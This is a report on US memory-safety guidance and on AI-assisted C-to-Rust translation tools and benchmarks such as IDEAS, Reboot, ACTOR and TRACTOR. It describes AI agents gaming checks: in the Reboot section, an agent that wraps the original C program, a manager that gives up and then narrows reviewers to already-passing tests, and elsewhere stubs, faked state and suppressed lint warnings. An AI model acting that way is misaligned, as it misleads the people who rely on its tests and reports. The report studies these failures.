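In June 2025, the NSA and CISA published an information sheet, *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development*, that asked for much less than the 2023 guide. That guide had called for companies to "eventually eliminate memory unsafe code in their products". The NSA (2025) asks organisations to consider whether adopting memory-safe languages is practical, says that they need not completely rewrite existing code, and offers advice on making other languages safer. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* still describes memory-safe languages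 as the most comprehensive protection against memory flaws.

### What companies object to

The most obvious objection is cost. In their March 2024 position paper *Secure by Design*, Google engineers Rebert and Kern agreed that memory bugs were widespread and among the leading causes of vulnerabilities in unsafe code. But Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++, and the company said that year that rewriting all of it would probably remain "impractical" (Fozi, 2025, *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages*).

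Like Google, the agencies favour gradual change. They suggest that a company that has to rewrite a system anyway, for example because it has become hard to extend, should switch to a memory-safe language at the same time. Williams, in *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities*, summarises the 2025 advice as gradual adoption that focuses on high-value modules.

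The agencies also argue that migration will recover some of its cost. Memory bugs are hard to diagnose, so companies often have to pull their most senior developers off other work to fix them, and every emergency release takes up customers' time too. This is plausible, but the 2023 guide doesn't estimate the savings or the cost of migration, and the open-source study by four agencies says that doing so would take further analysis. The guidance would therefore be little help to a company deciding whether to rewrite a particular library.

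The 2023 guide also treats migration as work for human programmers and gives no advice on automatic translation, which DARPA's TRACTOR programme is meant to make possible. If AI makes rewriting much cheaper, the agencies' advice to be selective about old code may prove too cautious.

The garbage collectors in languages such as Java and Go use memory and processing time and can cause unpredictable delays. The agencies consider these effects negligible on modern hardware but admit they can matter on small devices. Rust avoids the problem, and CISA and its partners say it can match the performance of unsafe languages. Stuart Madnick, an MIT professor quoted by Fozi, thinks the speed of C and C++ may still be an advantage in some defence systems and in programs that need enormous computing power, including some AI models.

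The agencies largely accept the objection for embedded systems and operational technology (the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power grids). Their advice is least specific for these systems, which include some of the most critical infrastructure. The devices often have little memory or processing power, fewer memory-safe languages are available for them, and their operators care most about reliability. The agencies say that any new language would first need proven performance, reliability and ability to respond within a guaranteed time, along with tools for building and testing programs that are as good as the current ones.

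Many companies also have few programmers who know Rust, and Fozi notes that people who have built careers on C and C++ may be reluctant to switch. The agencies advise companies not to wait for the perfect candidate. They report that some organisations have done well by hiring people who know several languages, often including C and C++, and giving them a mentor and an intensive course. The agencies also want companies to tell universities which skills they need, because many computer science degrees teach little about the dangers of unsafe languages.

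Missing libraries and tools are another substantial barrier, according to CPO Magazine's account of the 2025 information sheet. The agencies expect most developers to mix safe and unsafe code for the foreseeable future, with checks on what passes between them. This approach keeps migration affordable but leaves the foreign function interface (FFI) in place, where Rust's guarantees are weakest.

Some of the opposition was probably about legal risk. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, called the guide controversial and reported that people in the industry saw it as a possible first step towards holding software makers liable for flaws. Even a voluntary list could matter in court, because a customer suing a vendor could point out that the government had called the vendor's practice dangerous.

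### After January 2026

Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies met the deadline. The guide asked companies to publish their roadmaps but not to send them to CISA, and it set no penalty for companies that had none. Even at Google, one of Rust's most committed users, Android's developers were still adding nearly as much C++ as Rust in 2025.

CISA was still asking software makers for roadmaps in August 2026, when it published a review of vulnerabilities from the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency wants them to eliminate common classes of flaws and publish roadmaps for the rest. Zorz thinks too many vendors have moved too slowly and criticises CISA for not explaining why years of voluntary pledges achieved less than it had hoped. The article gives a journalist's opinion of secure development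 in general and doesn't show how many memory-safety roadmaps exist.

The review includes some evidence for concentrating on memory flaws. CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used has more than 1,400 entries. Memory flaws rank much higher there than in general lists of common weaknesses, according to *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026). Command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's input as an operating system command, also ranks much higher, but a memory-safe language doesn't prevent it.

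The review also gives a reason to put patching first. Most break-ins in the period were by opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for publicly known flaws. Where a patch existed, installing it would have stopped such an attack sooner and more cheaply than a rewrite.

But Zorz reports that CISA urged companies to act quickly because it expects a sharp rise in AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and attackers who can automate every step of an attack. *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) also gives attackers' use of AI as the reason for the review. CISA's warning covers injection and access-control flaws as well as memory flaws, so it supports removing whole classes of flaws more than it supports Rust in particular.

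CISA has no law to rely on, so it hopes that customers will pressure software makers. It encourages them to make security a condition of their contracts and to ask vendors which classes of vulnerability they have eliminated. A large buyer might get an answer, but CISA acknowledges that small businesses and consumers already bear too much of the burden of security.

The guidance on memory safety was part of Secure by Design, CISA's campaign to make software companies responsible for the security of their products. The agency still uses the name, for instance in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, but the two people who led the work, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have left. They helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products. In November 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety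 organization* that they wanted to develop that work further outside government.

Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek address the problem of poor data in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a joint response from two institutes to a government consultation. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities and propose four structural changes to the CVE system.

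CISA, meanwhile, has fewer people to promote any of this. In October 2026 it was still recovering from major staff cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). It also has to help companies cope with a flood of reports of bugs found with AI. In September it stopped publishing weekly lists of new vulnerabilities as part of a shift towards telling companies which flaws to fix first (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*).

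The US government's Gold Eagle programme, a vulnerability clearinghouse that uses AI, has a similar purpose. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

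## How does AI translate C into Rust?

A translator from C to Rust has to supply three facts that safe Rust requires and C code doesn't record: which part of a program owns a block of memory, how long an array is, and what kind of data an untyped pointer points to. Translation tools differ mainly in how they recover these facts and in how much freedom they give an AI model to do it.

### What the C code leaves out

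*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function from iodine, a program that carries internet traffic inside domain name (DNS) queries. The function reads a domain name from a network packet. It receives the packet as a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) and the packet's length as a separate number. C does not link the two. A Rust programmer would use a slice, which holds the address and the length as one value. To write that, a translator has to notice that the two parameters belong together and then change every caller to match.

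Another parameter, `char **src`, is a pointer to a pointer, which could mean many things. Here it marks a position in the packet, and the function moves it forward while reading. In idiomatic Rust, as a skilled Rust programmer would write it, the function uses an ordinary number for the position. A translator can only make that change after working out what the pointer is for.

Ownership is just as hard to see. When a C function returns the address of a block of memory, the caller may have to free the block or may only be borrowing it, and the function's declaration can look the same either way. Rust has different types for the two cases, so a translator has to follow each block from the call that allocates it to the call that frees it, through every variable that holds its address.

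C programmers also use `void *`, a pointer that doesn't specify the type of the data it points to. They must rely on convention to keep the type consistent across functions that share the pointer. Safe Rust has no equivalent, so the translator must infer the type from how the program uses the data.

C and Rust also differ in smaller ways. Any C pointer can be null, meaning it points to nothing, but a Rust reference can't, so the translator has to decide whether a missing value is legitimate. A `char *` can point to text or to arbitrary bytes. Any C function can change a global variable it can see, while idiomatic Rust makes the variable constant or protects it from simultaneous changes.

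### Translation by fixed rules

c2rust, the usual starting point for automatic translation, avoids most of these decisions. It uses Clang, a C compiler, to turn the program into a tree that represents its structure, converts the tree into a Rust one, and writes that out as code. Every C pointer becomes a raw pointer. The expression `ptr[n]` becomes `ptr.offset(n as isize)`, with no bounds check, because c2rust doesn't know where the array ends. Functions become unsafe, and calls to the C library still go to the C library.

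Wallach showed how c2rust translates a tiny C program that prints "Hello" and the name the user typed. The Rust version is more than thirty lines long. Many of those lines rebuild C's argument list from Rust's, and the program still prints the greeting with C's own `printf`. Where the C has `argv[1]`, the Rust has `*argv.offset(1 as libc::c_int as isize)`, which calculates an address and reads whatever is there. If the user types no name, the translation crashes just as the original does. Wallach's hand-written Rust version takes a few lines, contains no unsafe code and uses an empty name if the user typed nothing.

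The c2rust version removes no memory flaws, but it gives a team a Rust program that usually works from the first day. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) tried c2rust on six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Four of the translations passed all their tests, but one failed every test because c2rust mishandled data structures of variable length. The output was two to four times as long as the original C.

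Researchers have built tools that apply further rules to clean up c2rust's output. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. Laertes replaces some raw pointers with safe references and uses the compiler's errors to find which replacements work. Crown uses a constraint solver to infer which pointers own their data. Neither tool can determine what a piece of code is for, so they can't, for example, replace C's numeric error codes with Rust's type for results that may be errors.

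Fixed rules can produce safe Rust if programmers accept tighter limits on the C they translate. *Scylla* (2024) describes a tool that handles only a subset of C. Programmers first restructure their code until the tool accepts it, which took only small changes in the case studies. The translation is deterministic, so reviewers can predict and audit it. This makes the tool attractive for cryptography, where a tiny mistake can do serious harm, but its translations are not formally guaranteed to be correct.

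### What a language model can add or lose

A language model can often infer the purpose of code from its names, comments and uses, as Gemini did with Wallach's login program. But a model free to restructure code can also change what the code does.

*His2Trans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small hash table library. One C function turns text into a number used to look it up, and stops at the first zero byte. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a Rust version that uses every byte it receives. If memory holds `ab`, a zero byte and then `cd`, the C function processes only `ab`, while the Rust version processes all five bytes. The project's tests all passed because they couldn't call this private function directly.

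This change may never matter, since a program that only stores ordinary text wouldn't be affected. But the model made it deliberately and wrote a test to confirm it. Some changes are welcome, such as removing a crash, but the C code doesn't show which of its behaviors other programs rely on.

A large program doesn't fit in a model's prompt, and models sometimes leave out whole sections when they translate long files. If the model translates each function separately, the pieces may define shared types differently and fail to compile together. Most recent systems therefore use conventional software to divide up the work and check the results.

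### Combining rules with a model

One solution is to build the frame of the Rust program first. *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) converts a C project's types and function headings into Rust and gives each function a placeholder body, so the whole project compiles before the model has translated any function bodies. The model then replaces the placeholders one by one, and each new body has to fit the existing headings and types.

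EvoC2Rust also gives the model patterns, written by experienced programmers, for C features that Rust lacks. For example, C's `for` loop works differently from Rust's, so the model writes `c_for!`, a shorthand that the compiler expands into code that behaves like the C loop. If the project doesn't compile, the tool has the model fix mismatched brackets, applies preset rules to common errors, and sends the remaining errors back to the model. It keeps only the repairs that reduce the number of errors. The patterns should reduce accidental changes in behaviour, but they leave the Rust looking a lot like C.

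Another approach is to choose what goes into the model's prompt. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, map which functions call which and translate from the bottom up, so that when the model translates a function, Rust versions of the functions it calls usually exist already. Their system, DepTrans, searches the finished Rust code for the closest match to each C type or function that the new code needs, and adds each match to the prompt.

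DepTrans uses a small model trained for the task, with rewards for causing fewer compiler errors and for passing tests. The trained model's translations compiled slightly more often than those of a model over four times its size that lacked this training. Where a project has no usable tests, DepTrans asks the model to look for differences between the C and Rust versions. This is a weaker check than running the code, because a model that misread the C once may misread it again.

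Sartakov instead starts from c2rust's output and has a model rewrite it one function at a time. Sartakov compares this to replacing the planks of the Ship of Theseus one by one. The program stays runnable throughout, so when something breaks, the latest change is probably the cause.

The model begins with functions that call no others in the program. It describes what each one does and then rewrites it in idiomatic Rust. The new version must compile and follow set rules, such as using slices for buffers and avoiding C's memory functions. The whole program, iodine, must then carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds and complete a download. If it fails, the system runs the old and new versions on the same input, records what each does, and shows the model where they differ.

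Global variables come last because they need locks, which let only one part of the program use the data at a time. When Sartakov added three locks at once, the program compiled and opened its connection but transferred nothing, because it was waiting for a lock that was never released. Rust's compiler doesn't detect such deadlocks. After that, the system converted one variable at a time and tested the program after each change.

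A person still had to handle some problems that spanned multiple files. c2rust translates each C file separately, so a data structure used in six files became six incompatible Rust types, and functions that used it couldn't move until somebody merged the types. About a third of the pointer arithmetic in c2rust's version remained at the end, in code that exchanges data with the operating system.

ENCRUST also starts from c2rust. In any gradual rewrite, giving a function safe parameters breaks every caller that still passes raw pointers, so ENCRUST splits the function in two. An outer function, or wrapper, keeps the old name and parameters so that old callers still work. The wrapper converts the raw pointers into safe types and calls a new inner function that does the original function's work.

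Sim and colleagues illustrate this with a function that counts the quotation marks in a piece of text. The wrapper converts the text's address into a Rust type for C-style text, and the inner function does the counting. The inner function treats text that isn't valid UTF-8 (the standard encoding) as empty, so it would count none of the quotation marks that a C loop over the same bytes would find.

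Mixing old and new code can also create memory flaws. If the wrapper gave Rust ownership of the text, Rust would free it when the inner function ended, which could introduce a use after free if an untranslated function still held its address. ENCRUST prompts the model to copy data held in C structures and never take ownership of it, but it checks only that the program compiles and passes its tests, which may miss a violation.

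The model gets five attempts at each function. If they all fail, ENCRUST restores the unsafe version and moves on, so the translated program always works but may keep some unsafe code. Once the functions are done, an ordinary program removes most of the wrappers by moving the conversions into the callers. An AI agent with 17 tools for searching, editing, compiling and testing then deals with global variables and other problems that span several files.

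### Intel's IDEAS, step by step

Intel researchers built IDEAS for DARPA's TRACTOR programme. It asks a model to translate C directly into safe Rust, without using c2rust. Conventional software, rather than the model, chooses what to translate next, decides where to put the result and runs any code (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*).

IDEAS first analyses the project's structure and build instructions. It divides the code into symbols (functions, data structures and global variables) and orders them so that each comes after the symbols it depends on. If several symbols depend on one another in a circle, the model translates them together. In libgit2, a library for working with the version-control system Git, one such circle contained 133 symbols.

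For each symbol, IDEAS then builds a prompt that includes the full Rust code of functions one step away in the map of calls, but only the headings of more distant ones. This shortens the prompt, and Arvinte and Cornelius found that it didn't make the translations worse. A Rust function's heading already contains the memory-safety information its callers need.

The prompt also includes C code that uses the symbol, because it often shows what the symbol is for. Hundreds of functions may use one data structure, so IDEAS ranks them by how much difficult memory handling they contain. Untyped pointers count most, followed by pointers to functions and then by unions, which store different kinds of data in the same bytes. A function with even one more untyped pointer than another ranks higher, no matter how many ordinary pointers the other has.

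The model then translates the symbol. IDEAS puts the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every translated file, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe section. If the code doesn't compile, IDEAS asks the model again, up to a set number of times. If every attempt fails, it stops and outputs what it has translated so far.

The rest of the program is still in C and can't call the new Rust code directly, so IDEAS adds a C-compatible wrapper. A standard tool, bindgen, generates the wrapper's heading from the C code, and the model may write only the body. IDEAS rejects the wrapper if even one byte of the heading has changed. Wrappers often need unsafe code, but IDEAS keeps them separate from the safe translation.

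IDEAS then builds a program that is part C and part Rust and runs any available tests on it. If a test fails, the model translates the symbol again from scratch. If all the tests pass, IDEAS keeps the translation and its wrapper and moves to the next symbol. When everything is in Rust, IDEAS can discard the wrappers and the unsafe code in them, but C programs can then no longer call the library.

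Data structures come early in this order, and a bad choice can harm every function that uses them. Arvinte and Cornelius show how IDEAS handles a structure that stores text in linked blocks. In C, each block has eight bytes of text and a raw pointer, `next`, to another block. The pointer may be null, and its type doesn't show which code should free the next block.

In the Rust version, `next` has the type `Option<Box<StbdsStringBlock>>`. `Option` means that there may be no next block, so code has to check before using it. `Box` means that each block owns the next one, so freeing the first block frees the whole chain. The C type would allow two blocks to share a successor or the chain to loop back on itself, so the Rust type is only correct if neither happens.

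To check the structure before translating any function that uses it, the model also writes code that converts a chain from C to Rust and back. In one test, a block containing the numbers 1 to 8 points to another containing 9 to 16. After the round trip, both blocks must have their original contents, and the second must still point to nothing. Arvinte and Cornelius acknowledge that the model could write a test that always passes, because it writes the structure, the converters and the test in a single response.

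Their other example is a header for an array, with a field called `hash_table` of type `void *`. The structure alone doesn't show what type of data the field points to, but a function elsewhere that searches the table treats the pointer as the address of a `stbds_hash_index`, another structure in the program. IDEAS finds that function and includes it in the prompt. With that information, the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the field the type `Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>` in all ten attempts.

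Intel's translation of a command-line program based on libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, shows why testing matters. Intel translated the program without using its tests. The result compiled and had no unsafe code, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The Rust code compared the addresses of two values instead of their contents. The model had also left some file functions as empty stubs, which still compiled. A developer working with an AI agent got the command working with about eight hours of work.

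IDEAS also can't produce safe Rust for code that controls hardware directly or contains assembly language.

### Scripted pipelines and free-running agents

IDEAS translates one symbol at a time, so the Rust program tends to keep the C program's structure. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues built Reboot for interpreters, where the C structure can suit Rust poorly. An interpreter's code for a feature such as exception handling is scattered across many files, and a good Rust version may organise it quite differently.

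Reboot therefore divides the work by feature. AI agents first remove features from the C program, one or a few at a time, until almost nothing is left. They translate this smallest version into Rust, then restore the features in reverse order. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the smallest version could only print fixed text. The agents restored numbers and arithmetic first, and regular expressions (patterns for searching text) near the end. Every version is a complete program that Reboot can test.

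Between these milestones, the agents may reorganise the code as they like. In mujs, the C code for regular expressions tracked its memory in a shared structure so that it could free everything after an error. It also used a C feature that jumps out of several functions at once. The Rust version gives each piece of data its own owner and has functions return either a result or an error, which changed the signatures of many functions. Such a redesign is harder in IDEAS, which settles each data structure before translating the functions that use it.

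AI agents with more freedom need more supervision. In Reboot, one agent translates, another runs the tests and looks for cheating, and a third checks code quality and rejects unsafe sections. A manager agent reads their reports and decides what happens next. An ordinary program stops the manager from skipping steps, such as finishing before the code review. Reboot asks a person for help only when the agents are stuck, which happened 29 times across the six interpreters.

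The agents cheated when, as an experiment, the researchers had Reboot translate pocketpy, an interpreter of about 23,000 lines, without dividing it by feature. The translating agent produced a program that just ran the original C version. After the testing agent caught this, the managing agent eventually declared the task too complex and gave up. The researchers removed that option for a second attempt. The managing agent then told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed, which satisfied the program enforcing the steps.

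With the work divided by feature, Reboot did finish pocketpy. All six translations passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests the agents had never seen. Reboot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may need less supervision. But a better model might also find subtler ways around a check, so the tests need to stay outside the agents' control.

His2Trans compares a scripted system with a free-running agent more directly. The scripted system fixes the Rust program's files and function headings in advance, and shows the model how programmers handled similar code in earlier migrations. On ten modules of OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system, both this system and Claude Code working alone produced code that compiled, but His2Trans passed about 95% of the tests and Claude Code 80%.

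Claude Code's mistakes often looked plausible. One C function notifies another program when a service changes status. Claude Code's version checked its inputs and returned a success code but never sent the notification. Its version of another function loaded drivers from a conventional Linux folder instead of the one OpenHarmony uses. The compiler can't detect either mistake, because both versions are valid Rust.

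On eight small, self-contained projects, Claude Code and His2Trans both passed every test, and Claude Code's translations contained about half as much unsafe code. The comparison isn't quite fair to Claude Code, because its instructions didn't require it to keep the C-compatible functions that His2Trans had to preserve. It might have done better on OpenHarmony with stricter instructions.

A scripted pipeline seems safer for a library that other C code will keep calling, because it fixes the interface before the model starts. A free-running agent is more useful for a standalone program that has good tests and needs a different internal design. Scripts may also reduce the need for a powerful model. Sartakov found that Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, needed the fewest attempts, though this result comes from a single project.

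### What changes for C++

C++ hides more of a program's behaviour than C does. When an object goes out of scope, C++ automatically runs a function called a destructor, which may close a file or notify another part of the program. Classes can inherit behaviour from other classes. Several functions can share a name, and the compiler chooses between them by the types of their inputs. Templates let the compiler generate versions of the same code for many types. A translator may therefore have to read several files to work out what one line does.

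*Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write down what the program must do before it writes any Rust. This specification includes the public functions, how each one fails, and which resources it uses. The model then plans the Rust files, writes a first version, and improves it using checks of whether it compiles, whether it meets the specification, and whether it contains avoidable unsafe code.

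None of the seven programs compiled at first, but all the finished versions did, and they passed about 92% of their tests. When the researchers removed the check against the specification, the programs still compiled but passed only 28%. In a messaging library, for example, the code that ran after a message was sent marked the job as complete but did not notify the part of the program registered to receive that update.

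Req2Rust also shows why a low count of unsafe lines can mislead. When Claude Code translated OpenHarmony's window manager, it produced no unsafe code, partly because it replaced calls to the graphics system with Rust variables that only imitated that system's state. Req2Rust kept the calls, which have to be unsafe because they cross the FFI, so its version scored slightly worse on this measure but was still connected to the graphics system.

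*Cpp2Rust* (Popescu, Gouveia and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed rules, without a language model, to translate a subset of C++ into entirely safe Rust. The Rust program counts the references to each piece of data, frees the data when none are left, and checks the borrowing rules while it runs. The translator therefore doesn't have to work out a single owner for everything in advance, but the program does extra work each time it runs. This slowed WOFF2, which compresses web fonts, by only 2%, but Brunsli, an image compressor that makes heavy use of pointer arithmetic, ran six times slower.

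## How well do translators perform in DARPA's TRACTOR programme and other tests?

By late 2026, the best translators passed the tests for more than 90% of the small C programs that researchers use as benchmarks. They did much worse on large programs. When six TRACTOR teams tried to translate a library of about 100,000 lines, only one came close to a correct result. Even on small programs, some translation mistakes go undetected because many tests leave out the inputs that would expose them.

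### How TRACTOR works

In December 2022, Wallach pitched DARPA the idea of replacing C. The agency announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024, and the teams started work in June 2025. DARPA's announcement, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), set the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code. In it, Wallach said a chatbot's translation was already "often very good, but not always".

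DARPA chose six teams, whose approaches range from machine learning to programming-language theory. At least five have described their work publicly. Intel's IDEAS and the University of Washington's ACTOR rely most heavily on language models. IDEAS has a model translate one small piece at a time. ACTOR, described in *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026), gives a coding agent the whole C project and lets it choose its own strategy. ACTOR's translation prompt is at most 536 words long. A second prompt tells the agent to test its Rust against the original C and fix any differences.

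The other three teams put more weight on conventional program analysis:

- Galois, a software research company, is working with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. According to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, their translator rewrites C in small steps and uses program analysis to guide and check the model's changes. A second tool compares the behaviour of the C and Rust versions, including programs that do several things at once.
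- Aarno Labs and MIT are building Tenjin. It uses Aarno's existing analysis tools to work out what a C program does, then produces Rust along with tests to catch new mistakes, according to Aarno Labs (2025).
- Researchers at Wisconsin–Madison, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois received $5 million for ForCLift, which aims to prove mathematically that a translation is correct. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, quotes Alvin Cheung, one of the researchers, who calls this "a complex and unsolved problem".

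MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams for DARPA. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's method. The teams receive some of the test programs six months before an evaluation and don't see the others in advance. During the evaluation, each translator gets the C code and its build instructions, but not the test inputs or the expected outputs.

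A translation passes if it produces the same output, error messages and exit code as the C program on every test input. A library must also leave its data in the same state. The laboratory currently skips inputs known to cause undefined behaviour, so these scores don't measure how a translator handles the memory flaws that justify the move to Rust. Evaluators examine those cases separately and informally.

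The laboratory also measures safety, speed, memory use and how idiomatic the Rust is. It measures safety by counting the operations that only unsafe Rust allows. It judges how idiomatic the code is using Clippy, a tool that flags poor Rust, and human graders who score six aspects of the code from 1 to 5.

Translators can look better on these measures than they are. One team's translation contained a safe version of a function, but the unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it did all the work itself instead. Other translations turned off certain Clippy warnings throughout a project.

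The tests become harder over time. The first battery of tests avoids heap memory and concurrency. The second adds heap memory, untyped pointers and data that a program can change through several pointers. Three larger projects accompany the batteries: a Perlin noise generator, which creates textures for computer graphics; SPHINCS+, which produces digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers; and a heavily modified version of libgit2.

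### Scores on small programs

In February 2026, Wallach said it was too early to call any team a winner or loser. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from TRACTOR's first evaluation report, in which the teams' translators passed an average of 82.2% of the first test battery. The best passed 98.7% and the worst 48.0%.

Farrukh and colleagues also tried their own translator, ORBIT, on 13 of the 15 programs that the six teams had failed most often. ORBIT passed nine, or 69%. Their program-by-program figures imply that the teams averaged 49% on the same 13. The comparison favours ORBIT because the researchers picked programs on which the teams had done badly, without regard to ORBIT's own weaknesses.

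Some of ORBIT's failures came from small differences between C's standard functions and their nearest Rust equivalents. One C function for printing text stops at the first zero byte, while the Rust function that ORBIT chose prints everything. In another program, the C code calculated a power with 64-bit numbers and ORBIT's Rust used 32-bit ones, so some results differed slightly.

Arvinte and Cornelius report results for IDEAS on the second battery, which has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. Without feedback from tests, IDEAS completed 73 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63 with GPT-5.4. When it ran tests during translation and retried after failures, it completed 75 with Claude and 70 with GPT-5.4.

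A project counts as complete only if it passes all its tests. Claude's score rose from 99.0% to 99.4% and GPT-5.4's from 87.8% to 92.1% on a looser measure, the percentage of individual tests passed. The stricter measure is more useful to somebody who wants to replace a program, though some projects have only one test.

IDEAS used tests written by experts for feedback, and most real projects don't have tests that good. But Intel got equally good results with tests that another model wrote from the C code alone.

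Schesch and Ernst compared ACTOR with other translators on both batteries, Perlin noise and SPHINCS+. They ran ACTOR with three coding agents: Amazon's Kiro, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With Kiro, ACTOR passed 325 of 338 cases (96%), while the rule-based translator c2rust passed 204 (60%).

However, 128 of the 338 cases are different builds of SPHINCS+, all from the same 6,611 lines of C. Separating them from the other 210 changes the picture:

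| Translator | Other cases passed (of 210) | SPHINCS+ builds passed (of 128) | Unsafe share of all its Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 197 | 128 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 203 | 116 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex (GPT-5.4) | 200 | 44 | 39% |
| c2rust | 204 | 0 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single request | 156 | 0 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, single request | 154 | 0 | 10% |

ACTOR's whole lead over c2rust comes from one program, SPHINCS+. On the other programs, c2rust passed slightly more cases than any version of ACTOR. c2rust failed every SPHINCS+ build because two C files declare the same function with different return types. It copied both declarations, and the resulting program compiled but didn't work properly. ACTOR detected the conflict and resolved it, which is a real advantage.

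ACTOR's testing step also helped mainly with SPHINCS+. With Kiro, it raised the number of successful SPHINCS+ builds from 36 to 128, but added only three passes among the other 210 cases. SPHINCS+ produces digital signatures, which have to match exactly, so even a simple test reveals a mistake in the calculation.

These results suggest that the harder task is preserving a small C program's behaviour in safe Rust, since c2rust usually preserves the behaviour with fixed rules. About half of ACTOR's Rust is unsafe, partly because the tests require each translated library to be a drop-in replacement for the C one, so it must accept C's raw pointers. IDEAS has to meet the same requirement, but it keeps the unsafe code in separate wrappers around a safe translation. On the second battery, its best score, 94% of projects, is close to c2rust's 93%, although the sets of cases differ slightly. IDEAS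 is therefore better evidence than ACTOR that AI can make small programs safe without breaking them.

### What happened with libgit2

DARPA also had the six teams' translators attempt libgit2. Schesch and Ernst quote DARPA's verdict that "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct". That team's translator, ACTOR, also had the highest score for idiomatic code, 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the next best. This account comes from ACTOR's own developers and doesn't say how many tests the translation passed.

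Intel separately translated a command-line program built on libgit2. IDEAS, using Claude Opus 4.6, produced about 116,000 lines of Rust, slightly more than the original C. The model never failed more than four times in a row before producing code that compiled. The finished translation compiled without unsafe code and `git help` worked, but `git blame` and other commands crashed.

Intel had withheld the program's tests to find out how easily a developer could repair the result. The repairs took eight hours over four sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They corrected the faulty comparison and the empty file functions, and added missing functions for the database where Git stores its data.

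After the repairs, the program's official benchmark ran without crashing, and `git blame` produced the right output on Git's own source code. Eight hours is very little time for a program of this size. But Intel confirmed identical output only for `git blame`, so other commands may need further repairs.

### CRUST-Bench and other tests of whole projects

Many researchers outside TRACTOR use CRUST-Bench, a collection of 100 C projects published in April 2025. The projects average just over 900 lines each. People wrote the Rust function signatures in advance, and the translator has to fill in the rest. At first, OpenAI's o1 model solved 15% of the projects, or 37% when it could see which tests failed and revise its code.

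Scores have risen quickly. Schesch and Ernst cite later results from the benchmark's leaderboard, where GPT-5 solved 43% without test feedback and 70% with it. ACTOR solved 56 of 87 projects without seeing the tests and 82 with them. Schesch and Ernst left out the other 13 projects because their tests contained errors, which the benchmark's creators have since fixed. Even if all 13 counted as failures, ACTOR would still have solved 82% of the projects with the tests.

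The difference between 56 and 82 comes more from the tests than from mistakes by ACTOR. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that ACTOR completed only after seeing the tests. They concluded that in 21 of them, ACTOR had first reproduced the C program correctly, but the test required something else. For example, one C library prints a line break after each entry, but the Rust test rejects the final one. The other five projects had real translation mistakes. By this count, ACTOR had translated 77 of the 87 projects correctly without the tests, and some of its later gains came from departing from the C program's behaviour.

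Farrukh and colleagues tested ORBIT on 24 CRUST-Bench programs, all but two of them over 1,000 lines. ORBIT has separate agents translate, compile and test the code, and uses ordinary software to check their results. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, its translations of 22 programs passed all the tests, and at most 1.4% of the Rust in any program was unsafe.

In another test, the same model translated one program, LTRE, from a single prompt without ORBIT's other steps. The translation compiled and passed its tests, but it included only 64% of the C program's functions and 3% of the original tests. The full ORBIT system translated every function and test, but its translation failed because the Rust behaved differently from the C. A simple pass rate would therefore rank the incomplete translation higher.

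Reboot translated larger programs, and all six of its language interpreters failed some of the tests that its agents had not seen. Dividing the work by feature still improved pass rates on those tests by 6% to 20% compared with using the agents alone. The researchers also confirmed that translating the JavaScript interpreter mujs eliminated buffer overflows and use-after-free flaws present in the C version. These results suggest that a translation can be safer than the original but still behave incorrectly in many cases.

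### What the scores miss

In November 2026, Hassnain, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, tested how far such scores can be trusted. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 translators that use language models. Eleven had released both the original C and their Rust in a form others could run. Hassnain ran both versions on the same generated inputs and counted a difference only if the C program's behaviour was well defined.

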